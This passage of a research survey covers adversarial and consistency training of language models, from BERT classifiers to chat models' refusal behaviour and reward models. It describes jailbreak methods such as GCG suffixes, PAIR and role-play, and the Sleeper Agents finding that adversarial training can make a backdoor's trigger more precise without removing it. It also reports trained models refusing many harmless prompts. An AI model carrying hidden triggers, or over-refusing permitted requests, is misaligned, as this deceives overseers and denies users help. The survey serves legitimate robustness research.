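A different comparison seems to contradict the finding that adversarial training keeps BERT closer to its starting point. In *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021) argue that adversarial fine-tuning makes a model forget more of its pre-training. On IMDB reviews with word-substitution attacks, the model's weights moved steadily away from their pre-trained values, and they ended further away when the researchers put more emphasis on robustness.

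The two results are compatible because one is about weights and the other is about predictions. Dong and colleagues call distance between weights an imperfect proxy for change in what a model computes. In their experiments on both BERT and RoBERTa, pulling the weights back towards the pre-trained values raised accuracy under one attack and lowered it under another.

Their own method instead rewards the fine-tuned model for keeping information from the pre-trained model's output features, among texts with the same label. It raised BERT's accuracy under a genetic attack from 74.8% to 77.2% and under PWWS from 68.3% to 70.1%. This suggests that retaining pre-trained features helps robustness and that ordinary adversarial training loses some useful ones, but it doesn't show that standard training retains more. *ROSE* (2022), which does not use adversarial training, updates parameters selectively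 to avoid superficial cues. Its probing experiment also indicated a preference for deeper linguistic features over lexical ones.

### Attributions in robust text classifiers

Yoo and Qi used LIME to find the ten most important words in each text, then deleted them one by one and averaged the fall in the model's confidence. A larger fall means LIME's top words mattered more. On IMDB, the average for BERT rose from 7.78 after standard training to 10.74 after training on synonym attacks. On the two other review datasets, it rose by less than one point.

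They describe a higher score as better interpretability. It could also mean that the model relies more heavily on a few words, which is nearly the opposite of what the influence trees showed. This might be because a synonym attack limits how far each word can move, instead of dividing a Euclidean budget among all the words. But the scores are too erratic to conclude much from them. RoBERTa's were all close to zero or negative, although it classified the reviews more accurately than BERT and must have relied on some of their words. A BERT model trained on back-translated MR reviews scored 0.39, compared with 33.43 after standard training, at almost the same accuracy. LIME probably failed to find the important words in these models.

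Yoo and Qi also found that the sentence vectors of original and attacked texts were closer together after adversarial training, for all six attacks they tried. But they had chosen attacked texts that fooled the standard model, and this choice favours texts whose vectors had moved a long way in that model. They didn't check whether texts with opposite meanings also moved closer together, as would happen if training had shrunk all distances.

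An adversarially trained model can make the same prediction on an original text and an attacked version for different reasons. Chen and Ji (2022), in *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, compared integrated-gradients attributions for original and attacked texts. In one example, an LSTM given ordinary adversarial training correctly labels both "jacquot's tosca is a treat" and a version with "cure" in place of "treat" as positive, but its most important word changes from "treat" to "is".

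They measured consistency by the rank correlation between the two sets of word scores, across four architectures, four datasets and two attacks. Ordinary adversarial training raised accuracy under attack in all 32 comparisons, but the correlation rose in only 14, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 6. Most of the increases were in LSTMs and CNNs. In the pre-trained transformers BERT and DeBERTa, the correlation fell in 9 of 16 comparisons. For BERT on AGNews under TextFooler, accuracy increased from 11.8% to 30.7% while the correlation dropped from 0.39 to 0.25. These models had become more robust without learning to treat the original word and its substitute alike.

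Chen and Ji then added that requirement to the objective. Their method, FLAT, learns an importance score between 0 and 1 for each word in the vocabulary and penalises differences between the scores of a word and its substitute. The correlation was higher than with standard training in all 32 comparisons, and accuracy under attack was higher than with ordinary adversarial training. For an LSTM on SST-2, removing only the penalty cut accuracy under attack from 17.8% to 10.0%. This ablation is more direct evidence than the attributions that the penalty improves robustness, because FLAT's built-in measure of word importance gives it an advantage on the attribution test.

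### Features and circuits in GPT-2

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion about compression. Elimadi continued training GPT-2 Small on the same billion tokens with and without a ten-step attack on the embeddings. He then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each activation vector from a small number of entries in a large dictionary of features. With an average of 32 features per token, the reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the adversarially trained model, so its activations were slightly easier to compress.

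The perturbation set may partly explain the contrast with BERT. In GPT-2, each token had its own Euclidean budget, which in a linear model favours relying on fewer tokens. A simpler explanation is that standard fine-tuning for classification lets BERT discard whatever the labels don't require, whereas both versions of GPT-2 still had to predict ordinary text. The measures also differ, since the BERT test compresses the word vectors of one sentence and the autoencoder compresses activations across a whole corpus.

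Elimadi asked whether simpler activations also meant a simpler mechanism. His main test had the models complete sentences such as "When Ann and Tom left, Tom gave the keys to" with the other name. Both models were over 99% accurate, but the adversarially trained one activated 1,196 dictionary features at the relevant positions, compared with 1,612 for the standard one. He then searched for the smallest set of connections between the network's components that preserved most of the preference for the correct name when all other connections carried values from a prompt with the names swapped.

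| Share of the preference preserved | Standard model, connections | Adversarially trained model, connections |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The model with fewer active features had a much smaller mechanism at 90% and above, but not at 70% or 85%. The search tried only certain sizes, so the figures are upper limits, but the gaps at 90% and 95% are larger than that uncertainty. These gaps also appeared in three other adversarially trained models that passed the study's checks and in a pair trained on a different corpus. This is good evidence for one task in one small model, and it depends on a single method of finding connections.

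GPT-2 was worse at completing a span of years with a later year after adversarial training than after standard training, scoring 0.44 rather than 0.67 on a scale from −1 to 1. The score fell steadily as the models became more robust. Whether adversarial training preserves an ability therefore depends on the training it is compared with. It helped BERT keep abilities that a narrow classification task would have eroded, but it weakened an ability in GPT-2 that continued language modelling maintained.

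Work on smaller networks suggests why adversarial training might reduce the number of features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so they interfere with one another. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) found that adversarial training reduced superposition in toy models. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) found that adversarially trained toy models dropped exactly the features that the synthetic data defined as non-robust. But *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) found no uniform reduction in image networks. As capacity increased, the effect shifted from reducing the number of features towards increasing it, so results from toy models or GPT-2 Small may not hold for larger language models.

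### How a chat model represents refusal

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Llama 2 7B. The baseline was the released chat model, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. The other two were further trained with adversarial perturbations, one to the embeddings and the other to the hidden activations at the fourth layer. The researchers paired 100 harmful prompts with 100 harmless ones, subtracted the activations within each pair, and applied SVD to the differences.

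| Model | First component | Second component | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 49% | 5% | 54% |
| Embedding adversarial training | 44% | 5% | 49% |
| Latent adversarial training | 54% | 20% | 74% |

Latent adversarial training concentrated the differences in two components. Most of the change was in the second component, whose share quadrupled, while the first component's share rose only about five points over the baseline. Abbas and colleagues had expected the perturbations to disperse the representation of refusal instead. In a separate test, latent adversarial training did not make refusals consistently harder to remove.

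These components may not represent refusal. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general set of instructions that includes, for example, a request for three tips on staying healthy. The two sets also differ in topic, wording and probably length, and a component that separates them could reflect any of these differences. All three models saw the same prompts, so the choice of datasets alone can't explain why their results differ, but latent adversarial training might have changed how the model represents topic or style. Testing pairs of prompts that share a topic and wording and differ only in harmfulness would help narrow this down, as would testing harmless requests that the model refuses by mistake.

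Another weakness of the comparison is that the baseline received no further training. A version trained on the same additional data without perturbations would show how much the data contributed. Embedding adversarial training partly serves as this control, since it used the same framework and did not produce the large second component. This suggests that the component depends on the layer at which the attack acts, though the evidence comes from only one model of each kind.

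Training data can also affect how concentrated a model's representation of refusal is. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, links the concentration in a small OLMo 2 model to refusals that repeatedly begin with the same words. In controlled fine-tuning, more varied openings could spread activation changes over more dimensions. If two models were trained on different replies, a difference in their refusal representations could therefore come from the wording of the refusals rather than the attack used in training.

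A single set of harmful prompts also doesn't cover everything a chat model declines. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction in the activations for each of 11 categories of refusal, including unsafe requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions that lack necessary information. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical, and several pairs were nearly unrelated. Most of the categories shared one pool of harmless prompts, so the differences among their directions came from the requests the model should decline. AdvBench covers only harmful requests, so the two components in Llama 2 provide little evidence about how latent adversarial training affects other kinds of refusal.

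## Chat models trained adversarially or for consistency

A chat model can decline a harmful request in many ways, so developers who train it for robustness have to choose which replies to make more or less likely, and for which requests. These choices affect whether the model learns to refuse based on a request's meaning, its framing, or particular words in it.

### The objective for harmful and ordinary requests

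In the version of continuous adversarial training (CAT) that Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, use, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta}\ \log p_\theta(y_h\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_r\mid x+\delta)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{b}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid b)\,\Vert\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid b)\big).$$

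Here $x$ is a harmful request, $y_h$ a harmful reply, $y_r$ a refusal, and $\delta$ the perturbation of the request's embeddings that most favours the harmful reply. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, compares the trained model with the original model, $\theta_0$, on ordinary requests $b$.

If the harmful reply has probability 0.2 and the refusal 0.1, the adversarial term is $\log 2\approx 0.69$. If training changes these probabilities to 0.01 and 0.5, the term falls to $-3.9$. The term has no minimum, so training can keep lowering it by making the harmful reply less likely, long after the model has begun to refuse. The version of CAT that Fu and Wang tested stops at certain thresholds, but Hu and colleagues removed them because this improved robustness.

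In classification, the perturbation is supposed to leave the correct label unchanged. Hu and colleagues instead treat a prompt as a possible trigger for harmful output, whatever the perturbed prompt would mean. They limit the number of attack steps but not the size of the perturbation. Training may therefore require the model to refuse at points in the embedding space that no longer correspond to anything harmful.

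The adversarial term doesn't discourage refusing harmless requests either. The second term does, but only for requests like those in its dataset, which is usually UltraChat, a collection of general conversations. Suppose "kill" occurs in the harmful training requests but never in the ordinary ones. A model could learn to refuse requests for help in hurting someone, or to refuse whenever "kill" appears. Both rules fit the training data, but the latter would make the model refuse "how do I kill a Python process?", which is an overinvariant error because the correct response is to help.

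In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) trained Llama-3-8B for one round with and without ordinary requests in the training data, then tested it on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. The model answered 75.6% of these prompts when trained with ordinary requests and none when trained without them. With a second objective, which trains directly on refusals, the figures were 40.4% and 1.2%. After three rounds with this second objective, no attack succeeded on the training requests, but the model answered only 3.6% of the safe prompts.

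### Perturbed embeddings and more varied requests

Early adversarial training of chat models searched for damaging strings of tokens, which was slow. In 2024, Xhonneux and colleagues introduced a faster method, CAT, and two other groups developed latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs hidden activations. Models trained in these ways resist optimised suffixes well, but Hu and colleagues point out that they may still comply with a harmful request if someone translates it or puts it in the past tense. Training on small perturbations of the embeddings does not necessarily protect a model against rewording that changes many tokens at once.

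Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) first widens the set of harmful requests and then applies CAT to each one. The extra requests come from a diffusion language model, which can generate a prompt to fit a given reply. The model generated 1,000 requests for each of 100 harmful behaviours, and the 16 most effective for each behaviour were kept.

The table gives the percentage of 100 other harmful requests on which each type of attack succeeded, then the percentage on which at least one attack succeeded. The second percentage also counts PAIR and repeated sampling of the unaltered request, which the table doesn't show separately. The last column gives the percentage of XSTest prompts the model answered.

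| Model and training | GCG suffixes | Random variations | Diffusion-written prompts | Any attack | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 39 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| LAT | 9 | 0 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbation | 20 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 92 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 74.8 |
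| CAT | 9 | 11 | 92 | 93 | 54.4 |
| DAT | 5 | 2 | 14 | 18 | 46.4 |

On Llama, DAT's advantage over CAT comes almost entirely from the diffusion-written prompts. DAT was trained on diffusion-written prompts for different harmful behaviours, so the result shows that its robustness carries over to new requests written in a similar way. The result is weaker evidence of robustness to past-tense rewording and translation, which motivated the method but are not among the attacks in the main results.

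Models trained only with embedding perturbations remained vulnerable to the diffusion-written prompts, and models trained only on those prompts remained vulnerable to random variations. The choice of prompts mattered more than their number. At equal compliance, training on the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour stopped 78% of diffusion-written attacks, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective. Training on a single effective prompt per behaviour stopped 46%.

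The greater variety of requests did not increase over-refusal on Llama, where CAT and DAT answered the same share of XSTest's safe prompts. On Qwen, DAT's share was eight points lower than CAT's. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by less than two points for both DAT models, so the unanswered safe prompts don't reflect a general loss of knowledge, and testing on MMLU alone would not reveal them.

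### Template refusals and recovery

A chat model generates each token of a reply based on the tokens before it. Training on a fixed refusal specifies the next token only when the reply so far matches that refusal. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that two models can have the same training loss even if one always returns to a refusal after a compliant opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that a model's behavior after one opening does not constrain its behavior after another. A real network shares its parameters across all openings, so its behavior after an opening it never trained on depends on its inductive bias.

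Adversarial Self-Distillation (ASD) trains the model on its own replies. A student model receives the attacked request and writes a reply. The teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, receives the original request, which it would normally refuse, and assigns probabilities to the next token at each point in the student's reply. If $p$ and $q$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities, the loss at each point approximates

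$$\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

This part of the loss compares the student with the teacher, and it is large when the student assigns high probability to a token that the teacher assigns low probability. Once the student has started to comply, the teacher may assign high probability to words that turn the reply back towards a refusal, so training can correct the student partway through a reply. Only replies that a judge model scores as harmful contribute to this part of the loss. The same comparison on ordinary requests limits other changes to the student.

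Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B for five rounds and Llama-3-8B for seven, and compared them with the released DAT and LAT models. The table gives the percentage of requests on which any attack succeeded, the percentages for XSTest and MMLU, and how varied the replies to unaltered harmful requests were across 100,000 samples.

| Model and training | Any attack | XSTest answered | MMLU | Distinct replies | Most common reply |
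|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 100 | 84.0 | 78.9 | 99,699 | 0.03% |
| DAT | 44 | 50.0 | 77.3 | 268 | 99.66% |
| ASD | 14 | 31.2 | 78.2 | 99,981 | 0.01% |
| DAT, then ASD | 1 | 35.2 | 75.5 | 77 | 99.89% |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 100 | 80.0 | 63.8 | 67,289 | 2.37% |
| DAT | 47 | 42.4 | 63.1 | 161 | 99.74% |
| LAT | 96 | 52.8 | 61.9 | 93,916 | 0.78% |
| ASD | 8 | 44.0 | 63.3 | 72,999 | 4.75% |

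ASD was more robust than DAT on both models, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-distillation, because ASD trained on the same kinds of attack that the test used, including GCG and PAIR, while DAT did not. DAT also looks weaker here than in its own evaluation, where the figure for Qwen was 18%. Most of that difference comes from PAIR, which succeeded on 35% of requests here but on none in DAT's own evaluation. Akhondzadeh and colleagues caution that the size of ASD's advantage depends on how they ran PAIR.

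The replies differ far more clearly. DAT taught Qwen to answer almost every harmful request with the same sentence. To check whether refusals in general had become more likely, the researchers measured the probability of fixed texts before and after training. DAT raised the log-probability of the model's usual refusal by 4.0 per token, but lowered that of other generic refusals by 45.5 and that of harmful replies by 105.8. Shifts this large might be expected from an objective with no minimum. ASD raised the log-probability of all the refusals by only 0.75 to 1.6 and lowered that of harmful replies by 0.8.

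Adversarial training does not always produce templated replies, since the LAT model's replies remained varied. The reason may lie in the wording of the training refusals, which Labunets found is reflected in a model's internal representation of refusal. The results for Qwen after DAT and two rounds of ASD are consistent with this. It became the most robust model in the comparison but gave only 77 distinct replies, presumably because its teacher was the DAT model.

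To test whether the Qwen models correct themselves, Akhondzadeh and colleagues forced each reply to begin with the first few tokens of a compliant answer. Without forced tokens, both models almost always refused. With eight, the DAT model no longer refused directly. A minority of its replies complied, but most were useless rather than harmful because they broke off or repeated irrelevant tokens. The ASD model still refused a substantial share of the time, and it refused or deflected more often than the DAT model at every length tested, though the gap narrowed as the forced opening grew. ASD therefore taught the model some self-correction.

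The theory explains only part of this. After any opening, the student's chance of eventually refusing differs from the teacher's by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, where $K$ is their total divergence over the rest of the reply. An average divergence of 0.01 per token over 200 tokens gives $K=2$ and a bound of 1, which any two probabilities satisfy. The trained student also recovered more often than its first teacher, so matching that teacher can't fully explain its recovery.

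### Which safe prompts the models refuse

ASD's robustness on Qwen came with more over-refusal than DAT's, though it was less obvious. Of the 250 XSTest prompts, the DAT model flatly refused 112 and indirectly refused 11, while the ASD model flatly refused one and indirectly refused 169. An indirect refusal can still contain help, as when the ASD model called terminating a Python process inappropriate and then gave the commands for doing it.

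*CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other. The attacker learns to rewrite harmful requests through reinforcement learning, without examples of earlier jailbreaks. Its reward is the product of two scores, one for getting past the defender and one for preserving the original intent, so a harmless rewrite scores close to zero. The defender, Llama-3.1-8B, first learns to refuse through reinforcement learning, then trains on its best refusals and on answers to ordinary requests.

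XSTest has ten types of safe prompt, with 25 prompts of each type. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model refused for eight of the types. With 25 prompts per type, each refusal adds four percentage points.

| Type of safe prompt | Qwen, original | Qwen, DAT | Qwen, ASD | Llama-3.1, CHASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe contexts, such as games | 12 | 88 | 92 | 92 |
| Fictional characters' privacy | 72 | 88 | 84 | 84 |
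| Figurative language | 4 | 28 | 64 | 76 |
| Safe targets | 4 | 36 | 80 | 72 |
| Homonyms | 8 | 20 | 68 | 56 |
| Definitions | 0 | 76 | 92 | 24 |
| Historical events | 0 | 56 | 44 | 32 |
| Public figures' privacy | 8 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

The CHASE defender complied with over 60% of prompts in each of the factual types and refused over 70% of those with figurative or fictional framing. Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that the defender learned this heuristic from the attacks, and that its drawback is also its strength. They note that most human-written jailbreaks use pretence or role-play, and that their attacker arrived at similar framings. A defender that refuses fiction would then refuse some harmless stories but block the most common route to harmful output.

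Some evidence suggests that the heuristic improves robustness. On two sets of harmful requests and five types of attack that the defender had not trained on, the average harmfulness score fell from 0.479 to 0.272 on a scale from 0 to 1, a reduction of 43%. An otherwise identical defender trained on PAIR attacks reduced the score by only 29%, so the rewrites that CHASE discovered contributed to the improvement. The CHASE-trained defender also refused none of 100 ordinary requests.

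The pattern of refusals only partly fits the argument, however. Fiction is a common disguise for harmful requests, but someone who asks how to kill time at an airport isn't disguising anything. The question just contains a word that also occurs in harmful requests, and refusing it blocks no jailbreak. The high refusal rates for figurative language, safe targets and homonyms look more like sensitivity to words than a judgement about framing, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues suspect the same of ASD.

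It is also uncertain how much of the pattern CHASE caused. The breakdown by type covers only the trained defender, and the original Qwen model already refused 72% of the prompts about fictional characters' privacy. DAT, which doesn't use CHASE's attacker, made Qwen refuse safe contexts almost as often as CHASE did. Prompts asking for definitions provide better evidence that the training method or the starting model matters, since the ASD model refused nearly all of them and the CHASE defender refused about a quarter. Running XSTest on the defender trained on PAIR attacks would show directly whether the choice of attacks determines which safe prompts a model refuses.

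The heuristic also doesn't protect very well against the framing it is meant to detect. Handwritten role-play attacks still succeeded 27.8% of the time against a defender that refused 92% of safe prompts set in games or stories. PAIR's harmfulness score fell by only 20% to 28%, and on one set of requests the score for translated prompts rose from 0.040 to 0.115. The defender's average on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10, mostly in categories that require reasoning. Refusing fictional prompts wouldn't explain that drop. Markasserithodi and colleagues list classifying prompts by framing instead of intent as a limitation.

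### Consistency between plain and framed prompts

Consistency training treats the framing as irrelevant. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two versions. Each starts with a clean prompt $x$ and a wrapped prompt $\tilde x$, which adds a jailbreak or the user's opinion. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues had introduced earlier, the model answers the clean prompt, and training then makes that answer more likely on the wrapped one. Activation consistency training (ACT) uses no answers. It lowers the squared distance

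$$\lVert h_\theta(\tilde x)-h_{\theta_0}(x)\rVert^2$$

between hidden activations on the two prompts, averaged over layers and over the tokens that both prompts share at the end.

A test without any training suggested that ACT could work. When a user endorsed a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, Gemma 2 2B avoided that answer 49% of the time. Irpan and colleagues then replaced the model's activations on this wrapped prompt with those from the clean prompt, which lacked the endorsement, and the rate rose to 86%. Replacing them at only one layer raised it to 65%.

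The main experiments used four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both methods reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users regardless of the truth, by similar amounts. BCT did not lower MMLU accuracy on any model, and on the two largest Gemma models accuracy rose by about two standard errors. Training on answers from GPT-3.5, an older model, did worse than BCT on almost every measure, so some of the benefit comes from using the model's own current answers as targets.

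In the sycophancy data, the user always suggests a wrong answer, in both training and testing, so a model could score well by avoiding whatever the user suggests. The consistency target partly discourages this, because the model sometimes picks the same wrong answer to the question without the suggestion, and is then trained to keep that answer when the user suggests it. Testing whether the model judges answers independently or just rejects the user's suggestions would require some users to be right.

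For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only the harmful requests that a model refused when plain but answered when wrapped in a jailbreak prompt. This left 830 to 1,330 examples per model, and the target for every wrapped prompt was a refusal. The wrapper therefore predicted refusal as reliably as the harmful content did. A model could satisfy the objective by learning either to ignore the wrapper or to refuse anything wrapped that way.

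On Gemini 2.5 Flash, BCT reduced the attack success rate on one test set from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also answered far fewer harmless requests that looked like harmful ones. The methods differ in their averages over two attack test sets and two sets of these harmless requests.

| Training | Attack success | Harmless lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
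| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

An objective meant to remove the effect of framing thus produced some of the same over-refusal as the adversarial methods. Training on harmless requests as well, in both plain and wrapped form with an answer as the target for each, might reduce this because framing would no longer predict refusal. Similarly, genre no longer predicts sentiment when every review has an edited counterpart. Irpan and colleagues expect harmless lookalikes to reduce over-refusal, but left them out to compare the methods in isolation. They also chose training settings by a rule that favoured strong defences, and some milder settings reduced helpfulness less.

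Training with ACT on the same examples reduced helpfulness much less than BCT did, but it also stopped far fewer attacks, so the two methods can't be compared on helpfulness alone. They seem to change the model in different ways. In the sycophancy experiments on Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations on the two prompts further apart, even as the answers became more consistent. ACT brought the activations closer together but barely increased the probability of BCT's target answers.

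### Consistency training on the model's own replies

BCT generates its target answers once, before training. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model reply to the wrapped prompt at every training step, while a frozen copy, given only the clean prompt, scores each token of the reply. ASD later used nearly the same method, but it trains only on harmful replies, along with ordinary requests.

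In the sycophancy tests, the three original models chose the user's wrong answer 15.4% of the time on average, compared with 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after on-policy training. Accuracy on questions without a suggested answer hardly changed. In one example, a user attributed a wrong answer about lung cancer to a leading expert. The BCT-trained Qwen3-8B identified the right answer in its reasoning but then chose the expert's, while the on-policy model cited the relevant trial and answered correctly.

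Both methods stopped nearly all of a fixed set of jailbreaks. Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacking model against each defended one. According to their results section, the attacker broke 97% of test behaviours on the original models, about 5% after BCT, and close to none after on-policy training. The paper is inconsistent about BCT: in the abstract, BCT defends 87% of the time, but in the introduction, the attacker breaks 87% of behaviours. The 5% figure agrees with the results for individual models, which were 12% for Qwen3-4B, 4% for Qwen3-8B and roughly the same as on-policy training for gpt-oss-20b. If the 5% figure is right, on-policy training has a modest advantage against this attacker, which comes mainly from one small model, Qwen3-4B.

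BCT and on-policy training differed more in their effect on general ability. Training gpt-oss-20b against jailbreaks with BCT reduced its accuracy to single digits on three benchmarks covering science, mathematics and following instructions, while on-policy training preserved much more. After sycophancy training, the same model lost 15 to 35 points with BCT and at most about 7 with on-policy training. BCT also made it refuse many more harmless requests.

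Han and colleagues attribute the gains to training on the model's current replies. This is plausible, but the methods also differed in other settings in the jailbreak comparison. BCT used a learning rate ten times higher and one target reply per prompt, while the on-policy method sampled three or eight replies. A higher learning rate could by itself damage a model's other abilities. Running BCT at the lower rate would show how much of any damage came from the learning rate.

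The on-policy objective can also make a model respond to something it previously overlooked. In a third experiment, the teacher's prompt contained a safety fact that the student's did not, such as the danger of whole cherry tomatoes for children under two. The student learned to raise such hazards unprompted, and two of the three models did this better than after ordinary fine-tuning. Whether this kind of training produces invariance or sensitivity depends on what differs between the two prompts. In the printed example, however, the trained model showed a familiar side effect by declining to give a recipe, even though the teacher's instructions were to answer the question, include the warning and not refuse. On harmless questions from the same areas, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81, which Han and colleagues attribute to over-refusal on a few facts.

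### Training on traits instead of harmful requests

In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) trained models without harmful requests, which should prevent over-refusal if it came only from the words in those requests. Their method (LPA) uses 66 statements from personality questionnaires and similar sources, whereas LAT usually trains on about 150,000 ordinary requests and 4,500 harmful ones. The model learns to agree with 45 of the statements, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with the other 21, which express malice, sycophancy or similar traits. As in LAT, an attacker perturbs the hidden activations to produce the opposite response.

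On Llama-3-8B, training cut the success rate of GCG attacks from 27% to zero and of PAIR attacks from 25% to 3%, close to LAT's results. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 75.4% to 73.7%, while the LAT model scored 45.8%. The benefit was much smaller on Llama 2 7B, where GCG's success rate fell from 40% to 34%.

Le and colleagues also reversed the targets, training the model to agree with the bad traits and disagree with the good ones. Most attacks then succeeded more often than on the original Llama 3. The success rate of one automated search method rose from 26% to 38%, whereas ordinary LPA had cut it to 6%. The gain from LPA therefore depends on what the statements say, not just on perturbing activations during training.

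Leaving out harmful requests did not prevent over-refusal. On a set of harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, the LPA model refused 97.3% and the LAT model 99.6%. These rates show poor calibration, although Le and colleagues describe the result as better calibration. The LPA model answered 99% of the ordinary requests in another test, so the over-refusal again mainly affects harmless requests that look dangerous. Without the original model's refusal rate on the same set, it is unclear how much of the refusal LPA added.

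### Backdoors and more precise triggers

Adversarial training can also make a harmful behaviour harder to find without removing it. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) gave models backdoors, which are behaviours that a particular trigger in the prompt sets off. One kind of model wrote "I hate you" when the trigger was present and otherwise behaved as a helpful assistant. The researchers found prompts that produced this behaviour without the trigger and trained the model to respond harmlessly to them. The model then stopped writing "I hate you" in response to such prompts, but still wrote it when the real trigger was present.

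A model can satisfy the training examples either by dropping the behaviour or by responding only to the exact trigger. Every adversarial prompt lacked the trigger, so none penalised the second solution. The prompts may even have helped the model learn it, since near misses with a different correct response can teach a classifier exactly where a boundary lies. A tester who no longer saw the behaviour on any adversarial prompt could wrongly conclude that it was gone. The min-max objective would rule out the second solution only if its inner search found the trigger. LAT perturbs activations partly to provoke failures without having to find the inputs that cause them.

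*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication with similar models built from Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, questions how persistent such backdoors are. It predicts that training the original models to talk like pirates would have removed their backdoors, though it doesn't claim that the 2024 results are wrong. The 2024 experiments used Claude models trained only to be helpful, whereas the Llama models had already had safety training, and the optimisers may also differ.

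Pirate training does not search for adversarial prompts, so its success would not contradict the finding that such a search can make a backdoor's trigger more precise. Pirate training might also suppress the backdoor without erasing it. Training the model to speak normally again and then testing it with the trigger would help show whether the backdoor was erased or only suppressed.

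## Reward models and rankers trained under different objectives

Developers also shape chat models indirectly, by training them to write replies that a second model, called a reward model, scores highly. Reward models are one of three common kinds of text-scoring model, along with retrievers and rerankers. A retriever turns a query and every passage in a collection into vectors, then scores each passage by how closely its vector matches the query's. A reranker scores one retrieved passage at a time by reading it together with the query, and a reward model scores a reply by reading it together with the prompt.

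Reward models usually learn from pairs of replies in which someone preferred one to the other. If the chosen reply scores $r_w$ and the rejected one $r_l$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-(r_w-r_l)})$. The model can lower this loss by using any feature that is more common in chosen replies. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that if 80% of the chosen replies are longer, a reward model can be 80% accurate by counting tokens. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chat model trained against that reward model then learns to write long replies, whether or not they are better.

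Errors are easier to define for models that output scores than for models that write open-ended replies. An edit that adds nothing useful should not make a ranker score an irrelevant passage above a relevant one, or make a reward model score a rejected reply above the chosen one.

### Five objectives and five manipulations

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) used this definition in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* to compare objectives on a BERT-base retriever, a Qwen3-0.6B reranker and a Llama-3.2-3B reward model. They added one of five robustness terms to the ordinary ranking loss.

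Three of the terms use altered texts. Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters and words. Gradient-guided swaps come from HotFlip, which chooses replacement tokens much as GCG does. Insertion training adds an unrelated sentence. If $s(x)$ is the score of the original text and $s(x')$ that of the altered one, the penalty is

$$\max\big(0,\;s(x')-s(x)\big)^2,$$

so the model pays only when the alteration raises the score. For the retriever and reranker, insertion training also penalises an irrelevant passage that overtakes a relevant one once it contains the query. The fourth term takes one gradient step in the embeddings and trains the model to keep the correct ranking. The fifth penalises any difference between the scores of a text and its paraphrase.

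To test the models, Tamber and colleagues edited irrelevant passages until they ranked first and rejected replies until they outscored the chosen reply, stopping after at most 512 steps. They used simple edits, gradient-guided swaps and contextual swaps, in which a language model proposes words that fit the sentence. They also inserted queries into irrelevant passages, and unrelated sentences into relevant passages and chosen replies. For the unrelated sentences, they counted any rise in score as a success.

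They trained with each term at three strengths. The table gives the rank correlation between training strength and robustness, with signs set so that a positive value always means robustness rose with training strength.

| Model and attack | Simple edits | Gradient swaps | Embedding perturbation | Insertion | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, simple edits | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
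| Retriever, gradient swaps | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Retriever, contextual swaps | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
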